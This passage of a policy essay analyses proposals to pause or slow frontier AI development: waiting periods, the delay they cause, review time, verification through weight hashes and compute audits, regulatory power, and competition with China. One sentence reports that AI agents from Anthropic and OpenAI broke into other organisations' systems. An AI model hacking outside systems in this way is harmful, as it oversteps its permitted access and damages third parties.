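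Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested something similar before any of these. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed "development speed limits", under which a company would work out how fast it could improve its models while its safety procedures still worked, and promise not to go faster. For instance, if it needed three months to test a model twice as capable as the last, it would not let capability double more than once every three months.

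Davidson also wanted companies to pause once AI had plausibly helped them make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, unless they already had strong protections such as outside approval of major decisions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to that pace, though METR measured overall progress and Davidson meant software alone. His limit exempts a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, but in a close race nearly every company will believe its rival fits that description.

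### How much delay would it cause?

Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days, and makes no progress on the next model until it is allowed to use the latest one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, to 134 days. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by 50%. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75%, reducing the number of new models from about three a year to fewer than two.

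The real delay would be smaller, because the company's researchers and older models keep working during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does,

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/s).

If s is 1.5, 90 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 60 days with the new one. The company loses 30 days, which adds 25% to the cycle instead of 75%.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
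|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| No progress at all without it | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

A waiting period therefore has little effect when each new model barely helps with research, and a much larger one when progress is accelerating quickly. This makes the rule easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research, because they would expect it to have little effect. The formula is only a rough guide, because it leaves out shortages of computing power and the time that training takes regardless of which model helped to prepare it.

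Simulations give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Using the same group's model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

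These estimates are not independent, and Lifland emphasises how uncertain his are. He also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly stronger models, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models 10% at a time. After five steps its model would be 61% better, although no single step looked significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

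Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so his waiting period would have to be longer or come with other measures to gain that much time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year if the limit started in January 2027. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds that the two approaches are about equally good and that combining them would be ideal, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag matters more later.

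Delaying one training run has much less effect. In Lifland's model, the benefit of Anthropic's six-week delay is only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so they can make up most of the lost time once training starts.

### What would reviewers do with the time?

A waiting period would give reviewers time to examine each model before that model could influence its successor, even if the wait hardly slowed the company down. For oversight, this review time may matter more than slower development.

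Going by METR's earlier work, Anthropic's 14 days might just be enough for a routine time-horizon evaluation if METR had access from the start. Sixty days would be enough for a review like that of Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, but an investigation as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would need the full 90 days.

A company could also audit a random sample of the code a model has written in testing. At two hours per change, eight engineers could check 300 changes in ten working days. But some problems take longer to appear, and annawang expects these to include faults that arise when many agents work together, when agents work on long tasks, or when they keep memories between tasks. For this reason, annawang suggests starting with a ten-day wait and perhaps extending it to 90 days as models improve.

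annawang's rule would ban all internal use of a new model during the wait except safety testing. In an emergency, an outside auditor could release one named version for a specific purpose, such as stopping another model that was already doing damage. Anthropic's 14-day commitment is much narrower. It covers research on more capable models, but it doesn't forbid other internal work or require anyone to examine the model before the two weeks are over.

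The reviewers' workload also depends on how often new models arrive. With a 90-day wait and a new model every 120 days, they would have at most one to review at a time. If a new one arrived every 30 days, three would be waiting at once, and the reviewers would have to divide their time or hire more people.

Companies can also use a pause for repairs. Amodei said the training delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 additional technical staff are moving to safety-related work, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. The number of issues fixed doesn't show how serious they were or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

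A company may be able to get much of the benefit of a pause without pausing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research on more capable models. In the model, taking it from customers early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule that also slowed capability research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. But if extra time helps mainly because people use it for safety work, a company that only waits will gain little.

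### What should end a pause?

A trading halt ends at a set time. A set end date works less well for a pause on an AI model, because the developer could do nothing for 90 days and then use the model regardless of what the tests had found. If the pause ends only when the developer meets a condition, the developer has a reason to act during the pause, but somebody has to judge whether it has met the condition, and the pause might never end.

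*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Such a pause would address the danger directly if people could agree on how to measure it. Anthropic's training delay also has a condition, but Anthropic alone decides whether that condition has been met. The UK AI Security Institute's restart after its July incident is a better model.

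A good rule would probably combine a minimum wait with a requirement that independent reviewers finish their work and find no serious problem. Amodei's plan comes fairly close, since an agency could lengthen the wait and the government could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is so weak. METR's doubts about Anthropic's own risk report suggest Lifland is right.

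### Is 14 days trivial?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's two-week wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. The six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

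The 84-day figure is generous to Amodei because Häggström assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock estimate only 37 days.

Amodei replies that the wait may get longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He defends the separate training delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown, still calls the two-week wait "non-negligible" and good practice for later.

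The point about practice is fair. Trading firms handled the fourth market-wide halt of March 2020 better than the first, and a company that has never kept a model away from its researchers will probably make mistakes the first time. But two weeks will not show whether Anthropic would accept the commercial cost of 90 days.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, companies get rules that suit them, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge has some basis, because large companies can more easily afford tests, audits and on-site evaluators.

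The waiting period is an odd choice for a company that wants to hold back weaker rivals, because it burdens most whoever has the strongest models. annawang includes a minimum level of capability, which would exempt small developers altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking comfortable rules would want the opposite on both points.

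The power to block a model is easier to abuse because officials could use it to favour one company over another. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about capping assessed risk, and notes that fixed shares of computing power would apply equally to everyone. Regulators who want to answer Sacks should therefore prefer fixed rules to case-by-case decisions where they can.

### Would rivals or China catch up?

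If one American company pauses alone, the others may overtake it, much as orders moved to other exchanges when only one halted trading. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that this would also make AI more dangerous, because precautions are expensive and a company can take them only if it has a lead, which pausing would give away. (The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) At least one of Anthropic's competitors is not waiting. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

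A law covering every American developer would solve this problem within the United States but not abroad. The AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, a delay of three and a half to five months could use up from less than half of that lead to all of it.

If American companies paused, Chinese progress would probably slow too. Chinese companies rely partly on American discoveries and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It also warns that American companies are far from able to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Racing ahead might just give China better models to steal, while slowing down to improve security could widen the American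 lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the number of months by which the United States leads China matters less than computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can do the work of extra researchers. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If three American companies had equal shares, each would have only three times as much as China, which is still a large advantage. He also considers the objection that American export controls on chips might fail, which would reduce the advantage.

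Amodei argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, America could perhaps manage it alone. Lifland believes it will take many years, which is longer than any estimate of the American lead.

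### Progress saved up for later

Delaying training can also make the next model a bigger step. Suppose better methods double the efficiency of training every six months. If a pause stopped a company from training models for a year but allowed it to continue research, its next training run would start with four times the effective computing power. Reviewers would face one large jump, with no intermediate models to learn from.

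Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang. It could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and someone might steal the unused methods in the meantime. He therefore wants rules that slow research as well as training. A waiting period slows research somewhat by leaving researchers with weaker models, so they accumulate fewer unused methods.

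annawang lets companies continue training during the wait for a similar reason. If each test version of a model delayed the training of the next, developers would also submit fewer versions for testing.

### Should a company stop on its own?

Anthropic's measures are voluntary, and some critics want it and its competitors to go much further without waiting for a law. People call this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In its strictest form, the strategy is for employees who believe their company is building something that could destroy the world to resign and warn the press and governments.

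The blogger Scott Alexander opposed SURA in his post "Against SURA", though he also wants a pause. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, his "plan C" is for the more careful companies to stay ahead, use their lead to make their most powerful models safer, and release them only just before a less careful rival catches up.

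Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C is in effect the same as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead. In both, the people building a dangerous technology go faster because they trust themselves more than their rivals. This is a serious problem for Alexander, because a rival can reason the same way, and plan C then gives both sides a reason to speed up.

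Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the burden of proof is on the company, because anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Häggström agrees and thinks the duty holds whatever competitors do. But Mowshowitz notes that the practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they seem, because Alexander still supports a global pause.

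In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a less drastic pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research. It would move the affected staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and resume if no other company paused. Irving argues that this may be easier than promising to pause if others do, because a company that made such a promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused.

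Irving's plan addresses much of Alexander's objection, since a company that can resume after a few months loses only part of its lead. But rivals who expect the company to resume can keep working until it does. Nobody knows how they would respond, though, and a short pause would be a way to find out without sacrificing very much.

### A ban on one activity

Regulators can also stop only the activity that went wrong. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

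Waymo also reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a good reason not to take the cars off every road. But few of those miles involved closures like this one, so the average is weak evidence of how the cars handle them. Barring the cars from freeways dealt with the specific fault and kept most of the service running.

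A waiting period is similarly narrow. The developer could sell its new model to customers while keeping it out of AI research, so it would lose less money than in a general halt. However, a violation would be harder to detect than a driverless car on a freeway, because AI research takes place on a company's own computers.

### How could anyone check?

When an exchange halts trading, it stops matching orders, so nobody has to check whether traders are obeying. A waiting period in AI development, however, would depend on the developer not using a model it already has.

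annawang's scheme starts with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Changing the weights changes the code. The developer would file the hash with an auditor, and the waiting period would run from that day. This fixes which version the developer must test and when its wait ends, without the developer having to hand over the model.

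The auditor would also need to know what the company's computers are doing. Larsen and Dean describe a system in which the company would record every job its chips run, including who started it, how long it took and which model it used. The company would sort the jobs by whether they could make its models more capable, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals against the records.

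Lifland points out several ways the company could cheat. It could run the new model on undeclared chips, have a model that officially serves customers do research for internal use, or use a competitor's newer model. Auditors would therefore have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, even though the rule concerns only one model.

Larsen and Dean think that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error matters most when the cap is low. A company allowed to use 5% for capabilities research could be using 11%, more than twice its limit. Under a 15% cap, the same error would bring the total to 21%, which is still bad but only 40% over the limit.

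Research is also hard to define. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the software that trains its successor is probably improving the successor. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also suggests that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce some rules on computing power, because many employees would have to keep quiet to hide a large violation.

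### Who can stop a model now?

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

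Restricting sales in Europe would not by itself stop a company in California from using a model to build the next one. Even the European Commission's power over testing is uncertain. After AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems, some lawyers argued that a research exemption put such tests outside the law, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

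The United States appears to have no comparable power specific to AI models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the state bills that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency measures. Such laws can reveal a danger, but they don't impose a waiting period. Amodei now considers transparency insufficient and wants mandatory outside testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for "regulatory authority with teeth".

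The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about existing powers. It thinks the American government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. But it acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency that could compel audits.

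Until Congress acts, Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary promise, from a company that has already dropped one commitment to pause.
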